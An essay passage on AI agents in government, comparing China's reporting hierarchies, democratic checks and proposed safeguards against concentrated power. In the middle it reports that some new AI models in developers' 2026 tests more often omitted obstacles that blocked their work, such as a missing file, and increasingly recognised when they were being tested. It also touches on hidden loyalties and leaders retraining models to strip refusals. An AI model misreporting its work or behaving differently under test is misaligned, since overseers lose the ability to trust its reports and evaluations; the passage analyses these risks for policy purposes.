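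Even a government run largely by AI agents would depend on people to supply chips and electricity, repair the sensors and guard the buildings. There would be far fewer of these people than there are officials today, so each would matter more. A ruler could pay or frighten a small group more easily than millions of officials, but the group could also coordinate against the ruler more easily.

### New people to depend on

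Rulers have tried to bypass their officials before. After a rebellion in the eighth century, China's Tang emperors began sending military orders through palace eunuchs because they found the regular civil service too slow. According to Niu, the eunuchs started as messengers, then decided which reports the emperor saw first, and eventually became more powerful than the chief ministers.

An AI system that sorts reports creates a similar position. If 10,000 reports arrive in a month and a leader reads the 20 that the system ranks highest, the leader sees 0.2% of them. Anyone who can adjust the ranking can hide a scandal from the leader without falsifying or deleting anything. J. Prefecture's propaganda department used the same method, but one adjustment to an AI system's ranking could affect the whole country.

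The companies that build and run the systems are one such group. Some operators of China's air monitors seem to have helped local officials, as a data company's manager did with Henan's health codes. Jennifer Pan, who studied J. Prefecture's leaked emails and is one of the two political scientists Truex interviewed, points out that governments relying on foreign models, whether Chinese or American, could also lose access if the supplier or the supplier's government cut them off. A government can avoid this by running a model on its own computers, which many Chinese developers allow by publishing their models for anyone to download.

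Data agencies and disciplinary bodies could gain more than companies do. Whoever decides which alerts to investigate can protect allies and pursue rivals. If the party's discipline commission looked into 90% of the alerts about one faction and 10% of those about another, each conviction could rest on real evidence even though the overall pattern was political. Local governments that disliked Zero Trust could switch it off, but they could not easily do that to a national system run by the body that investigates their leaders.

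The AI itself can also leave things out. In late 2026, developers reported from their own tests that some new models mostly behaved about as well as earlier ones, but in some tests more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work. Extra instructions made these omissions much less common. Developers also report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a good test result is less reassuring than it used to be.

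An AI agent that reports a job as finished without mentioning a missing file has no promotion to gain, so its reasons differ from a county leader's, but its report misleads the reader in the same way. The effect may even be worse, because a superior who expects county leaders to exaggerate can discount their reports, while few people yet know how much to discount an AI's.

### Would power gather in Beijing or in the provinces?

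AI may for now strengthen China's provincial leaders more than its national ones, because no national platform connects the systems that provinces and cities use to check officials' records.

This could still improve the information that reaches Beijing. In the earlier example, four tiers each added 5% to a true figure of 100, and Beijing received almost 122. If the province used AI to get true figures from the townships and added only its own 5%, Beijing would receive 105.

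But the province's leaders would now know exactly how large the exaggeration was, while Beijing would not. They could report 105, or let the counties' exaggerations stand and report 122. They would also control the databases that an inspector from Beijing would want to compare. When hundreds of officials lie separately, their lies tend to contradict one another, but a single office with all the records could make the records agree.

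Beijing can reduce this risk by keeping some data sources of its own, such as satellites and the national statistics bureau's survey teams. It could also demand direct access to provincial systems. Direct access would shift control from the provinces to Beijing, which would then face the same problem of checking whoever holds it.

### How would it differ in a democracy?

Elected leaders also depend on officials and have the same reasons to want obedient ones. But in democracies, courts, legislators and journalists can obtain information that the government would rather withhold. They uncovered the Dutch benefits scandal and helped end Australia's Robodebt scheme, though in both cases only after years of harm. In South Korea, parliament impeached President Yoon within two weeks of his declaration of martial law, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

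Courts and journalists rely on witnesses and sources inside the government, such as Sam Foote, the Phoenix doctor who revealed the false waiting times. If AI agents replaced most of a ministry's staff, fewer people would know what it was doing and be able to object. A new president could also change every agent's instructions in a day, whereas replacing thousands of civil servants takes years and usually attracts attention.

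Countries between democracy and autocracy may be at greater risk than either China or a stable democracy. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, note that China built its surveillance on decades of neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police. Governments without such a network can now buy cameras, software and databases as a package. Pei doubts that buyers will get as much control as China has, because they can't import the Communist Party's informants. Even so, a government may gain enough control to weaken its opponents while remaining far less capable than China's.

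Carrozza and colleagues also find little sign that technology has given Beijing complete control. Recorded protests in China have kept rising as digital surveillance has grown. This counts against the claim that near-total surveillance lets a government control nearly everything, though it doesn't show that surveillance failed, since it may have prevented other protests.

### What safeguards could work?

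Rulers have much more reason to accept safeguards that help them avoid being deceived than safeguards that help everyone else restrain them.

Rival sources of data help protect a ruler from false reports. China's environment ministry applied this idea when it split most provinces between two monitoring companies. If the sources use AI, their systems need to make different errors. Two systems that each miss 10% of false reports will together miss only 1% if their errors are unrelated, but still 10% if they make the same errors. Two agencies using the same model and database would probably miss close to 10%.

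Niu proposes that, for important decisions, AI systems also list the documents they found but did not use, with the reason for each. An inspector could then check, for example, whether complaints about one city were repeatedly left out. Niu would also require a pause before officials approve high-risk decisions, a written objection to each AI recommendation, and safety evaluators who can block a system's release and are independent of the teams that develop and optimise it. These steps take time, and if officials have eight minutes for each case, they are likely to treat the written objection as one more thing to approve.

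Publishing data lets outsiders check the government as well as its officials, as Brazil's independent forest monitors did under Bolsonaro. Molly Roberts, the other political scientist in Truex's interview, suggests that citizens could use AI to search millions of government documents for signs of corruption, which once required an organisation with staff. This works only if the government releases the documents and doesn't punish people for what they find.

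Courts can go further by ordering a government to stop. Australia's government conceded in a court case in 2019 that a Robodebt demand was unlawful. To stop a government from using an AI system unlawfully, a court needs to know what the system did, on whose instructions and why, and it needs judges whom the ruler cannot easily dismiss. Chinese courts have punished officials who tampered with air monitors, but the party controls those courts, so they are of little use against the party's own leaders.

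The most direct protection against a loyal AI workforce is to limit who can instruct it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules that stop AI from helping anyone seize power, and outside checks for hidden loyalties. A government could also require several independent offices to approve any change to the instructions of agents that handle policing, elections or the courts, and keep a log that legislators can read.

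Such rules are a drawback in an emergency, when a government may need to change its instructions within hours. Their effectiveness also depends on who can retrain the model, since a leader who controls the training can remove a refusal that earlier developers put in. Truex reports Roberts's view that AI cannot substitute for elections, the rule of law or the separation of powers.

While a government still needs officials to run the AI system, they can object to instructions that would make it loyal to one person. Once AI agents have replaced those officials, people who want to restore limits on control of the system will have lost one of their main ways to insist on them.
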